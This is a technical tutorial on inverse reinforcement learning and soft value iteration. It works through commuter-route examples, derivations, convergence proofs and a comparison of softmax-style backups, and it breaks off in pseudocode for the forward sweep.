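# Soft value iteration and maximum-entropy planning in reward learning

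## Learning a reward from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, which gives numerical scores to situations and actions, from a record of an agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and a computer searches for behaviour that maximises the total. IRL is useful when people can do a task well but cannot write down the trade-offs they are making, and driving is the standard example.

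Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods include a planning step. The method works out how an agent with a candidate reward would act, so that it can compare this with the observed behaviour. Soft value iteration is one way to do this planning. It is a form of maximum-entropy planning, which models an agent that pursues reward but also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random, as measured by entropy. Soft value iteration gives a probability for every action, rather than the single best action that ordinary planning gives.

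### A driver as a decision process

Suppose a driver goes from home to work every morning. The usual formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has these parts:

- states s, here the junctions where the driver has to choose;
- actions a, the roads leading out of a junction;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance of arriving at s′ after taking a in s (on a road map these are all 0 or 1, but a ferry that may not sail would need something in between);
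- a reward r(s,a), which for a driver is naturally negative, a cost in time or annoyance;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t;
- a horizon T, the number of steps, which may be infinite.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) made this assumption when modelling real drivers, and treated the destination as a state where costs stop.

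A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a trip is its discounted total reward, Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ), and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. A demonstration ζ is a recorded sequence of states and actions. In IRL, the analyst has the demonstrations and every part of the MDP except r.

This section uses a very small map with two routes a driver can take from home to work. The town route follows a street to the town junction (4 minutes) and then another street to work (9 minutes), for a total of 13 minutes. The ring route follows the motorway to the ring-road exit (8 minutes) and then a street to work (4 minutes), for a total of 12 minutes.

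### Hard value iteration

The value V(s) of a state is the best expected return obtainable from it. Hard value iteration computes it by applying this rule over and over:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ E V(s′) ]

The quantity in square brackets is the action value Q(s,a). One sweep updates every state. For each action in a state, it adds the immediate reward to the current estimate of the next state's value, then keeps the largest total as the original state's new value.

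Suppose the reward is minus the travel time in minutes, γ = 1, and all values start at zero. The first sweep gives −9 at the town junction and −4 at the ring-road exit. It also gives −4 at home, the reward for the short street into town, because the junction values it uses are still zero. In the second sweep, the totals at home are −4 − 9 = −13 through town and −8 − 4 = −12 by motorway, so home gets −12. A third sweep changes nothing. Each sweep carries information about the far end of the trip back by one road. When γ is below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge from any starting point.

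The resulting policy takes the maximising action in each state, which here means taking the motorway every morning. Computing this policy requires the transition probabilities. When these are unknown, Q-learning applies the same backup to one observed transition at a time, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*.

### Why learn a reward at all

The obvious alternative is to copy the behaviour by fitting a direct mapping from states to actions, treating each recorded action as correct. This can work well when new situations resemble the recorded ones. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that retracing a recorded trajectory doesn't work on a highway, because the traffic is different each time. They also admitted that, although they could drive competently, they could not confidently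 write down a reward function for driving well.

A reward carries over to new situations because one can plan with it again. If the motorway closes, a copied rule whose only entry is "at home, take the motorway" is useless, but a reward with one penalty per minute on streets and another per minute on the motorway can still be used to rank the remaining routes.

Abbeel and Ng compared reward learning with direct imitation on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which had a hidden reward. Moves failed 30% of the time. Their method came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrated trajectories. A learner that repeated the expert's action in cells the expert had visited, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more trajectories. The comparison favours reward learning, since their method was given the transition probabilities and features in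 which the hidden reward was exactly linear.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If the reward r is zero everywhere, every policy has return zero and is therefore optimal, including the observed one. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and proposed heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy performs clearly better than the alternatives. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, an observation they credit to a 1998 paper by Russell.

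Even if we exclude the zero reward, many rewards are consistent with the driver's behaviour on the small map. Let p be the penalty for a minute on a street and q the penalty for a minute on the motorway. The ring route has a total penalty of 4p + 8q and the town route 13p, so if a driver always takes the ring route, we learn only that 8q is no more than 9p. The driver might find motorway minutes slightly worse than street minutes, or might enjoy them.

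Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that rescaling a reward never changes the optimal policy, while other differences do change it, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. Suppose a new route opens, 14 minutes long and all motorway. If q = p, the new route costs 14p against 12p for the old one, and the driver ignores it. If q is half of p, the new route costs 7p against 8p, and the driver switches. Both rewards fitted the old behaviour perfectly. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, start from this difficulty. IRL is meant to produce behaviour in new settings, but the rewards that fit may lead to different policies there, so the analyst needs another criterion for choosing one.

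### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to get good behaviour without settling which reward is the true one. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a). For the driver, φ could hold the street minutes and the motorway minutes of a road, and θ would be (−p, −q). The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of the features:

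μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ) ]

Since the weights are constant, they factor out of the sum, and the expected return of π is θ·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return for any θ.

Suppose that over 20 mornings the driver took the ring route 15 times and the town route 5 times. The averages per trip are 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 13 = 6.25 street minutes and 0.75 × 8 = 6 motorway minutes. Any policy with these averages costs the same per trip as the driver's own behaviour, which is 12.25 if every minute costs 1 and 9.25 if motorway minutes cost half as much.

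Approximate matching is good enough. Write θ* for the unknown true weights, scaled so that their length is at most 1, and μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations. Then

|θ*·μ(π) − θ*·μ_E| ≤ ‖θ*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

whenever the two feature vectors lie within ε of each other. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In practice one estimates μ_E from a finite number of demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng showed that the number sufficient for a given accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of features. If the true reward is not quite linear in the features, the loss grows in proportion to the size of the misfit.

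The guarantee concerns return, and Abbeel and Ng said explicitly that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. The guarantee also applies only to the MDP in which the matching took place. If a motorway closes, for example, matching the expert's feature averages on the old map does not guarantee a matching return on the new one.

The learned weights can still look sensible. In a simulator, one of the two authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The learned weight on collisions was −0.0767 for a style that avoided other cars and +0.2340 for one that tried to hit them. This evidence is qualitative because there was no true reward to compare the weights against.

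### One loop inside another

The search for suitable weights has the same outline in most IRL methods:

```
1  guess the reward parameters θ
2  plan: compute the policy π for the reward r_θ
3  compare π with the demonstrations
4  adjust θ to reduce the mismatch
5  repeat from line 2 until the mismatch is small
```

Line 2 is the inner loop, because planning takes repeated sweeps over the states, and the rest is the outer loop. Heim (2019), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes alternating between finding a policy and updating the reward as the most common trait of IRL algorithms. In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, line 2 was hard value iteration, and line 4 chose the weights under which the expert beat every policy found so far by the widest margin. Their driving experiments ran the outer loop 30 times, which required solving 30 planning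 problems.

*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the same structure as a two-level optimisation problem:

minimise over r: L(π_r, D), where π_r maximises the expected return J_r(π)

Here D is the set of demonstrations and L measures the mismatch. The paper notes that several policies may tie for the maximum, in which case the problem may need a rule for selecting one to be well defined.

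### Where the hard planner fails

A natural choice for L is the likelihood, the probability of the recorded behaviour under the model. The likelihood of a demonstration is the product of π(aₜ|sₜ) over its steps, multiplied by transition probabilities that do not depend on θ. Under a hard planner with a single best action in each state, each π(aₜ|sₜ) is 1 or 0, so one suboptimal step makes the likelihood zero.

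If every minute carries the same penalty, the five trips through town in the 20-morning record have probability zero, and so does the whole record. Changing the penalties slightly leaves the likelihood at zero, so there is no slope to show which way to adjust them. The likelihood is positive only where the two routes tie exactly, at 8q = 9p, and there an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides how often the driver takes each.

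A single mistake by the driver makes the problem worse. Suppose the map also has a two-minute loop round the block at the town junction, and on a twenty-first morning the driver misses the turn, goes round once and then carries on to work. If street minutes have negative reward, the loop was an error and has probability zero. If they have positive reward, the driver should have kept circling. Street minutes must therefore have zero reward, which gives the town route zero reward, and the ring route can tie with it only if motorway minutes have zero reward too. The all-zero reward is the only one that gives the record any probability.

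Real drivers often don't take the fastest route. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, put GPS devices in cars in Minneapolis–St Paul and analysed 25,157 trips by 143 people. About 34% of all trips, and 13.5% of commutes, followed the fastest route exactly. A hard planner that minimises only travel time would give probability zero to more than 5,000 of the 6,059 commutes.

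Part of that gap may come from the choice of reward. Drivers care about things other than time, and the study used average speeds, so a driver who avoided a jam that morning would count as deviating. But many people also used more than one route between the same two places. In three weeks of home-to-work trips, 95 people took 249 distinct routes, an average of between two and three each. A fixed reward with a single best route cannot explain that variety, whatever features it uses.

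Abbeel and Ng's method could accommodate varied behaviour by mixing policies. For example, a driver who chose a route at random before each trip, taking the ring route with probability three-quarters, would match the averages. Ziebart and colleagues objected that many mixtures can match the same averages, and that the method has no principle for choosing among them. The method therefore does not determine how likely a particular route is.

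Another simple fix is to let the modelled driver take the best road with probability 1 − ε and a random road otherwise. Gammelli and colleagues describe this ε-greedy rule as a way to make a learning robot explore. It removes the zero probabilities, but it makes a wrong turn that adds ten seconds exactly as likely as one that adds an hour, and the likelihood still stays flat until a change in θ alters which road is best. The rule fits the Minnesota data badly because small errors were common in those data and large ones were rare. The chosen route was less than 30 seconds slower than the fastest in about half of the trips, and less than five minutes slower in almost 90%.

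So the inner loop needs a planner that gives every action some probability, gives worse actions less, and responds smoothly when θ changes. Gleave and Toyer explain how an entropy bonus gives every action some probability, which lets the model treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes and assign positive probability to any set of demonstrations. Soft value iteration computes the policy of an agent with this bonus by replacing the maximum over actions in the hard backup with a smooth maximum, the log-sum-exp.

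## Soft value iteration on a three-route problem

Soft planning over a whole map requires a rule for choosing in one state, so the derivation starts with a single choice. It then repeats the same calculation backwards through the trip.

### One choice at one junction

Suppose a driver at a junction knows the action value Q(a) of each road a. A hard planner would pick the road with the largest Q(a), but a soft planner chooses a probability π(a) for every road to maximize the expected value plus a bonus for randomness.

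Entropy measures the randomness: H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), with natural logarithms. It is zero when one road has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when n roads are equally likely. For two roads the maximum is 0.693. The temperature τ converts entropy into units of reward, so the driver's problem is:

maximise Σ π(a) Q(a) + τ H(π), subject to Σ π(a) = 1

A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of the constraint. Add λ(1 − Σ π(a)) to the objective and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

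Q(a) − τ log π(a) − τ − λ = 0

Now write V for the sum λ + τ, which is the same for every road. Solving for π(a) gives the soft policy:

π(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/τ)

The probabilities must sum to 1, and only one value of V makes them do so:

V = τ log Σ exp(Q(a)/τ)

This is the log-sum-exp. Exponentials are positive, so no probability can be negative and the problem needs no further constraint. The objective is also strictly concave, so this solution is the only maximum. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) prove this uniqueness in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*.

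V, introduced to handle the constraint, is also the value of the choice to the driver. Rearranging the policy formula gives Q(a) − τ log π(a) = V. The left side is the value of a road plus a bonus that grows as the road becomes less likely. Its average over all roads, weighted by their probabilities, is the objective. Since the left side equals V for every road, the maximum of the objective is V. Any other set of probabilities gives an objective lower than V by τ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the soft policy, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

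These formulas can also describe an agent with no taste for randomness. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that an agent who maximises its payoff makes choices with the same probabilities if its payoffs include random shocks from a particular distribution.

### Working backwards through a trip

Over a whole trip the agent collects a bonus at every choice, so it maximises

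E Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ,aₜ) + τ H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

At the last choice nothing follows, and Q(s,a) is just the reward r(s,a). The one-state solution applies and gives the soft value V of that state. One step earlier, an action brings its immediate reward and then puts the agent in a state whose soft value is already known:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E V(s′)

With these Q-values, the earlier choice is again a one-state problem that the same two formulas solve. The soft value V(s) therefore includes the bonuses from the current choice and all later ones, while Q(s,a) includes only the later ones. The expectation over s′ is outside the logarithm, so the agent takes a plain average over events it does not control, such as whether a ferry sails, and a smooth maximum over its own actions.

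Gleave and Toyer instead derive the same recursion from a single optimisation problem covering every state and time step. They fix τ at 1 and give each state's probabilities their own Lagrange multiplier. The soft values are rescaled versions of those multipliers.

The complete procedure is short:

```
inputs: r(s,a), P(s'|s,a), γ, τ, tolerance δ
V(s) = 0 for every state
repeat
    for every non-terminal state s
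        for every action a
            Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s')
        m = max over a of Q(s,a)
        V_new(s) = m + τ log Σ_a exp((Q(s,a) − m)/τ)
    V_new(s) = 0 for terminal states
    change = max over s of |V_new(s) − V(s)|
    V = V_new
until change < δ
π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ)
```

The only difference from hard value iteration is the line that computes V_new, where the hard version would use m alone. With a fixed number of steps T, a single backward pass from the last step replaces the repeat loop. The policy then depends on the time as well as the state, because a driver with two steps left may choose differently from one with ten.

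Some authors use costs instead of rewards, which flips the signs. The lecture slides *Maximum Entropy IRL (continue)* set V to zero after the final step and then compute it at each earlier step as −log Σ exp(−Q), a soft minimum of the cost. In an IRL algorithm, soft value iteration is the inner loop. For instance, the learner in *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2020) reruns it before every update of its reward weights.

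### The three routes

A map with only two choices is enough to follow every number. From home, a driver can take a direct road to work, of length 3, or a road of length 1 to a junction. From the junction, road a (length 1) and road b (length 2) both lead to work. The three routes have these total lengths:

- via a: 2
- via b: 3
- direct: 3

The reward for a road is −w times its length, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and arriving at work ends the trip with value zero. This example uses w = 1 and τ = 1.

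At the junction, Q is −1 for road a and −2 for road b, so

V(junction) = log(e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = log(0.3679 + 0.1353) = −0.687

The driver takes road a with probability exp(−1 + 0.687) = 0.731 and road b with probability exp(−2 + 0.687) = 0.269. The equal-totals property holds, since road a's value of −1 plus its bonus of 0.313 and road b's value of −2 plus its bonus of 1.313 both equal −0.687.

At home, the road to the junction has Q = −1 − 0.687 = −1.687 and the direct road has Q = −3. Then

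V(home) = log(e^−1.687 + e⁻³) = log(0.1851 + 0.0498) = −1.449

The driver heads for the junction with probability 0.788 and goes direct with probability 0.212. The route probabilities are therefore 0.788 × 0.731 = 0.576 via a, 0.788 × 0.269 = 0.212 via b, and 0.212 direct.

The iterative version converges to the same values. With all values initially zero, the first sweep gives −0.687 at the junction and −0.873 at home. The second corrects the value at home to −1.449, and the third changes nothing.

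The two routes of length 3 have equal probabilities, although one involves two choices and the other only one. To see why, write out the probability of going via b:

exp((−1 + V(junction) − V(home))/τ) × exp((−2 − V(junction))/τ) = exp((−3 − V(home))/τ)

The soft value of the junction cancels, leaving only the total length and the value at home. Nachum and colleagues prove that this cancellation holds for any sequence of actions, with discounting.

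Changing the temperature while leaving w at 1 gives the following results. The probabilities are rounded, so they may not sum to exactly 1.

| | τ = 0.25 | τ = 1 | τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(junction) | −0.995 | −0.687 | 1.304 |
| V(home) | −1.991 | −1.449 | 1.756 |
| Probability via a | 0.965 | 0.576 | 0.391 |
| Probability via b | 0.018 | 0.212 | 0.305 |
| Probability direct | 0.018 | 0.212 | 0.305 |
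| Expected length | 2.035 | 2.424 | 2.609 |

At τ = 0.25 the driver almost always takes the shortest route, and the soft values are close to the hard values of −1 and −2. At τ = 4 route length has little effect, and the route probabilities approach one third each.

Some values are positive at τ = 4, even though every road has a negative reward, because the entropy bonus outweighs the negative reward of the trip. From home, the expected reward is −2.609 and the bonus is 4.365. The bonus is limited on this map because the driver makes at most two choices. On a map with loops and no discounting, an agent might gain more by circling than by arriving, and the soft values could grow without limit.

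Only the ratio w/τ affects the route probabilities. For example, w = 4 and τ = 1 give the same probabilities as w = 1 and τ = 0.25. Route data alone therefore cannot show whether a driver cares strongly about length or makes few mistakes.

The example also shows a weakness of the model, which is that its predictions depend partly on how the analyst draws the map. Suppose a mapmaker records the two lanes of road b as two separate roads of length 2. The driver's options are the same, but the calculation now has four routes, and the probability of heading for the junction rises from 0.788 to 0.825. This happens because the soft planner counts every distinct action as a further source of entropy, whether or not a driver would see it as a separate option.

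### Keeping the exponentials in range

The pseudocode subtracts the largest Q-value, m, before it exponentiates. Mathematically this makes no difference, because adding a constant to every Q-value adds the same constant to the log-sum-exp:

τ log Σ exp(Q(a)/τ) = m + τ log Σ exp((Q(a) − m)/τ)

Subtracting the maximum before exponentiating matters on a computer because, in standard double-precision arithmetic, exp(x) overflows when x exceeds about 709 and rounds to zero when x is below about −745. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, encountered overflow in their experiments and recommend this subtraction.

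With negative rewards, the exponentials usually underflow instead. At the junction with τ = 0.001, the exponents are −1000 and −2000, so both exponentials round to zero and the program tries to take the logarithm of zero. Subtracting the maximum first changes the exponents to 0 and −1000. The first exponential is then exactly 1, the second still rounds to zero but does no harm, and V comes out as −1, correct to machine precision.

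After the subtraction, no exponent is above zero and at least one equals zero, so the sum lies between 1 and the number of actions. The policy formula cannot overflow either, because V is at least as large as each Q-value it is computed from.

A program that needs the likelihood of demonstrations should also compute the log-probability directly as (Q − V)/τ, rather than computing π and taking its logarithm. At τ = 0.001, the direct road has a log-probability of about −1000, which is easy to store, but the corresponding probability is so small that it rounds to zero. A single trip along the direct road would then give the whole record a likelihood of zero.

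### Convergence

In the three-route problem, the values stop changing after two sweeps because every route ends after at most two roads. In a problem with loops, the values may keep changing with each sweep, so we need a proof that they converge. There is a short proof for γ below 1.

Write T for the operation of one sweep on a table of Q-values:

(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ τ log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/τ) ]

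Take two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and let Δ be the largest absolute difference between them in any entry. Then Q₁ ≤ Q₂ + Δ everywhere. The log-sum-exp never falls when one of its inputs rises, and adding Δ to every input adds exactly Δ to the output. So the log-sum-exp of Q₁ in any state is at most the log-sum-exp of Q₂ plus Δ. Exchanging the two tables gives the same inequality in the other direction:

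| τ log Σ exp(Q₁(s,a)/τ) − τ log Σ exp(Q₂(s,a)/τ) | ≤ Δ

An operation that never increases the largest difference between its inputs is a non-expansion. The rest of the sweep only helps. The rewards cancel in the difference between TQ₁ and TQ₂, averaging over next states cannot enlarge the largest difference, and the discount factor multiplies it by γ. Therefore

‖TQ₁ − TQ₂‖ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

where ‖·‖ is the largest absolute entry. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, such a contraction has exactly one fixed point Q\*, and repeated sweeps approach it from any starting table. Kang gives this proof at τ = 1, and *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (2022) uses the same argument with an explicit temperature. The argument does not need a finite list of states either: *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves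 the contraction for general state spaces with bounded rewards.

Nachum and colleagues use a comparison argument to show that the fixed point V\* is optimal, which its uniqueness alone does not establish. In each state, the log-sum-exp is the highest achievable combination of value and entropy bonus, so backing up V\* with any policy π gives at most V\*. Repeating the backup with π converges to the value of π, which is therefore also at most V\*. The soft policy attains V\*, so no policy does better on the entropy-regularised objective.

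After k sweeps the error is at most γᵏ times the original error. To reduce it a millionfold, k must satisfy γᵏ ≤ 10⁻⁶, or

k ≥ log(10⁶) / log(1/γ)

At γ = 0.99 this is 13.816/0.01005, which rounds up to 1,375 sweeps. At γ = 0.9 it is 132, and at γ = 0.999 it is 13,809. The count doesn't depend on τ or the number of states, so the guarantee is the same as for hard value iteration. However, each sweep takes more computation on a larger map, and an IRL algorithm has to repeat the sweeps whenever its outer loop changes the reward.

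The stopping rule needs care for the same reason. If the last sweep changed no value by more than δ, the remaining error can be as large as δγ/(1−γ), which is 99δ at γ = 0.99. A program that stops when values change by less than 0.01 could leave them wrong by almost 1 at this γ.

The policy often converges sooner than the values. Suppose every value is too low by the same amount c. After the next sweep, every value is too low by γc, so the error shrinks at the slowest rate consistent with the guarantee. But the policy depends only on differences between Q and V within a state, and a common error cancels out of them. An analyst who needs only action probabilities may therefore be able to stop well before the 1,375th sweep. A sensible test is to check the change in π directly.

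At γ = 1 the proof does not establish convergence, because the multiplier no longer shrinks the difference. *Will it Blend?* (2018) observes that earlier convergence results cover only discounted problems, and sketches an argument for undiscounted problems in which the agent eventually reaches a terminal state.

### Soft values against hard values

How far can soft values stray from ordinary ones? In a single state, the sum Σ exp(Q(a)/τ) includes the term for the best action, and it has |A| terms, none of them larger than that one. Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

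max Q ≤ τ log Σ exp(Q/τ) ≤ max Q + τ log|A|

Each choice adds at most τ log|A| to the value, and a choice t steps ahead adds at most γᵗ times that amount. The geometric series sums to τ log|A|/(1−γ), so the soft value of a state lies between its hard value and its hard value plus this sum.

The gap equals this bound when all actions are equally good everywhere, so no smaller bound holds in general. The bound can be large. With four actions, τ = 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 1.386 × 100, or about 139 units of reward. In the three-route problem, the driver makes at most two choices between two roads, so the gap at home is at most 2τ log 2. At τ = 1, this limit is 1.386 and the actual gap is 0.551.

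A soft value is therefore a poor estimate of how much reward the agent will collect. Compared with the best policy, the soft policy gives up at most τ log|A|/(1−γ) in ordinary reward. It scores at least as well as the hard-optimal policy once the bonus counts, so extra bonus must make up for any reward it gives up, and the bonus over a whole trajectory can't exceed that amount. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) states this bound for the expected return, and *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) states it separately for every state.

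The bound is proportional to τ, which greatly overestimates the loss at low temperatures. Müller and Cayci prove in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) that the loss shrinks exponentially in 1/τ, at a rate that depends on the problem. They also prove a lower bound that matches up to a polynomial factor, so the exponential rate cannot be improved.

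The theorem concerns discounted problems, but the three routes show the same pattern. The loss is the expected route length minus 2, the length of the shortest route. It is 0.424 at τ = 1 and 0.035 at τ = 0.25. Halving the temperature to 0.125 cuts the loss to 0.0007, about one fiftieth as much. The loss falls this fast because each longer route is exp(−1/τ) times as likely as the shortest one, where 1 is the difference in length.

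Lowering the temperature also settles ties, which a hard planner must break by an arbitrary rule. As τ approaches zero, the soft policy approaches a single optimal policy, which Müller and Cayci identify as the one with the most entropy in a generalised sense. If all three routes had length 2, the driver would take each with probability one third in the limit, and so would head for the junction two thirds of the time.

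### Another operator called softmax

The word "softmax" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean the probabilities exp(Q/τ)/Σ exp(Q/τ), or the log-sum-exp, which is how Nachum and colleagues use it. It can also mean the average of the Q-values weighted by those probabilities:

B(Q) = Σ Q(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(a)/τ)

Asadi and Littman call this the Boltzmann operator. It seems a natural choice because it is the expected value of an agent that acts with soft probabilities. The log-sum-exp value V equals B(Q) plus the entropy bonus. At the junction, with τ = 1, the Boltzmann average is −1.269 and the bonus is 0.582, so V is −0.687.

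Without the bonus, the operator is no longer a non-expansion. For two actions with values 0 and 2 at τ = 1, the Boltzmann average is 1.762. If the second value rises by 1 to 3, the average rises by 1.096 to 2.858. A discount factor of 0.98 does not fix this, since 0.98 × 1.096 is still above 1. The log-sum-exp rises by only 0.922 for the same change.

The average can even fall when an action's value rises. With Q-values of 0 and −2 it is −0.238, but raising the second value to −1.5 lowers it to −0.274. The second action becomes more probable while still being the worse of the two, and this lowers the average by more than the action's higher value raises it. The log-sum-exp never falls when a Q-value rises, because its slope in each Q-value is the probability of that action, which is never negative.

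These failures can leave value iteration without a unique solution. Asadi and Littman built a two-state MDP with γ = 0.98 in which the Boltzmann backup has two fixed points for a range of temperatures. At τ of about 0.06, some updates moved the estimates away from both fixed points, and progress between them was extremely slow. They also ran SARSA, which learns Q-values from the actions an agent actually takes, on the same problem. Its estimates never stabilised, because random updates kept moving them from one fixed point to the other.

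They then tested how often this happens on 200 randomly generated MDPs. With the Boltzmann backup, value iteration failed to finish within 1,000 iterations on 8 of them, and 3 had more than one fixed point. With mellowmax, their name for a log-sum-exp that divides the sum by the number of actions, every run finished and no MDP had more than one fixed point. Mellowmax took 201 iterations on average, compared with 232 for the Boltzmann backup.

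Eight in 200 is a low failure rate, but it depends on how the test problems were generated, so it is weak evidence about road maps. The Boltzmann backup can also work well in practice. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) derives a performance bound for the backup and reports better test scores when it replaces the maximum in the training targets of deep Q-networks, which approximate Q-values with a neural network.

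The aim there is a high score, but IRL needs a single likelihood for each reward, because the outer loop compares rewards by the likelihood each one gives to the demonstrations. If a reward has two fixed points, it has two policies and two likelihoods, and the planner's starting values determine which likelihood the outer loop uses. Asadi and Littman note that several IRL methods use a Boltzmann operator to avoid zero probabilities, and they suggest mellowmax as a more stable replacement.

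The choice of backup affects the predictions even when every version converges. Each row of the table below uses a different rule for the value of the junction, with τ = 1. In every row, the driver then chooses between roads with probabilities proportional to exp(Q).

| Backup at the junction | V(junction) | Via a | Via b | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | −0.687 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
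| Maximum | −1.000 | 0.534 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| Boltzmann average | −1.269 | 0.493 | 0.182 | 0.325 |
| Mellowmax | −1.380 | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.350 |

Mellowmax differs from the log-sum-exp only by the constant τ log n, where n is the number of actions. In a discounted problem that never ends and has the same number of actions in every state, the constant lowers all values equally and leaves these probabilities unchanged. Here it lowers the value of the junction by 0.693 and leaves the direct road alone, so the direct road gains. (Asadi and Littman pair mellowmax with a different policy, which adjusts the temperature in each state.)

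Only the log-sum-exp gives the two routes of length 3 the same probability. If drivers use these routes equally often in recorded trips, an analyst who plans with the log-sum-exp can explain this with a penalty on length alone. An analyst who plans with the Boltzmann average would have to conclude that drivers also dislike something about the direct road.

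## Fitting the reward by likelihood on the same three routes

Suppose the driver on the three-route map makes ten trips to work: seven via a, two via b and one on the direct road. An analyst has this record and the map but doesn't know w, the penalty per unit of length. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the w that makes the record most probable. Route data determine only the ratio w/τ, so the example keeps τ at 1.

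### The probability of a demonstration

Under a soft policy, a demonstration ζ has probability

p(ζ) = P₀(s₀) Π π(aₜ|sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

where P₀ is the distribution of starting states. Since log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ, taking logarithms gives

log p(ζ) = Σ (Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ))/τ + log P₀(s₀) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

Only the first sum depends on the reward parameters θ. The other terms are zero on this map because every trip starts at home and each road always leads to the same place.

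At w = 1, the route probabilities found earlier give a log-likelihood of −0.551 for a trip via a and −1.551 for a trip on either longer route. The log-likelihood of the ten recorded trips is therefore 7 × (−0.551) + 3 × (−1.551) = −8.51.

### Expected reward minus soft value

Most of the sum of Q − V along a trip cancels. With τ = 1 and γ = 1,

Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ) = r(sₜ,aₜ) + E V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The log-probability of the trip via b is the reward of the whole trip minus the soft value of home, −3 + 1.449 = −1.551, because the soft value of the junction cancels, as before.

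When transitions are random, the cancellation is not exact on a single trip. E V(sₜ₊₁) is an average over the states the driver might have reached, and V(sₜ₊₁) belongs to the one state the driver did reach. The two agree on average if the demonstrations follow the transition probabilities that the planner uses. Under that assumption, Gleave and Toyer obtain

L(θ) = E_D[ Σ r_θ(sₜ,aₜ) ] − V_θ(s₀) + constant

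where D is the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories. They add that a finite set of demonstrations need not follow the true transitions exactly, though a large set should come close.

Because V_θ(s₀) is subtracted, the analyst can't raise the likelihood by adding the same bonus to the total reward of every possible trip. The bonus raises the expected reward of the demonstrations and the soft value of the start by the same amount, so it cancels.

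### The gradient

To improve θ, the analyst needs the slope of L. The reward term is easy to differentiate. For the soft value, recall that the slope of the log-sum-exp in each Q-value is the probability of that action. So

∇V(s) = Σ π(a|s) ∇Q(s,a)

∇Q(s,a) = ∇r(s,a) + E ∇V(s′)

Substituting the second line into the first gives a recursion with the same shape as an ordinary policy evaluation, in which ∇r takes the place of the reward. Following it to the end of the trip gives

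∇V(s₀) = E_π[ Σ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ) ]

The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

∇L(θ) = E_D[ Σ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ) ] − E_π[ Σ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ) ]

For a linear reward θ·φ(s,a), ∇r is φ(s,a), so the gradient is the demonstrator's feature expectations minus those of the soft policy, μ_E − μ(π). At other temperatures, the gradient is (μ_E − μ(π))/τ.

No derivative of the policy appears, even though π changes with θ, because π already maximises expected reward plus entropy. A small change in π therefore has no first-order effect on that objective, and only the direct effect of θ on the reward remains. This removes the need to differentiate through the planner's sweeps.

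In the example, each road's feature is minus its length, and w is the weight on that feature. At w = 1, the recursion gives ∇V(junction) = −(0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × 2) = −1.269. At home it gives 0.788 × (−1 − 1.269) + 0.212 × (−3) = −2.424, which is minus the expected length of a trip under the soft policy. The ten recorded trips have a mean length of 2.3, so the gradient per trip is −2.3 + 2.424 = +0.124. It is positive because the driver's routes are shorter on average than the soft policy's, so w should rise.

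### A backward sweep, a forward sweep and a subtraction

Most implementations compute μ(π) by a different route. Once soft value iteration has produced a policy, they follow that policy forwards from the start and record how often it visits each state:

```
backward:  run soft value iteration for r_θ to get π
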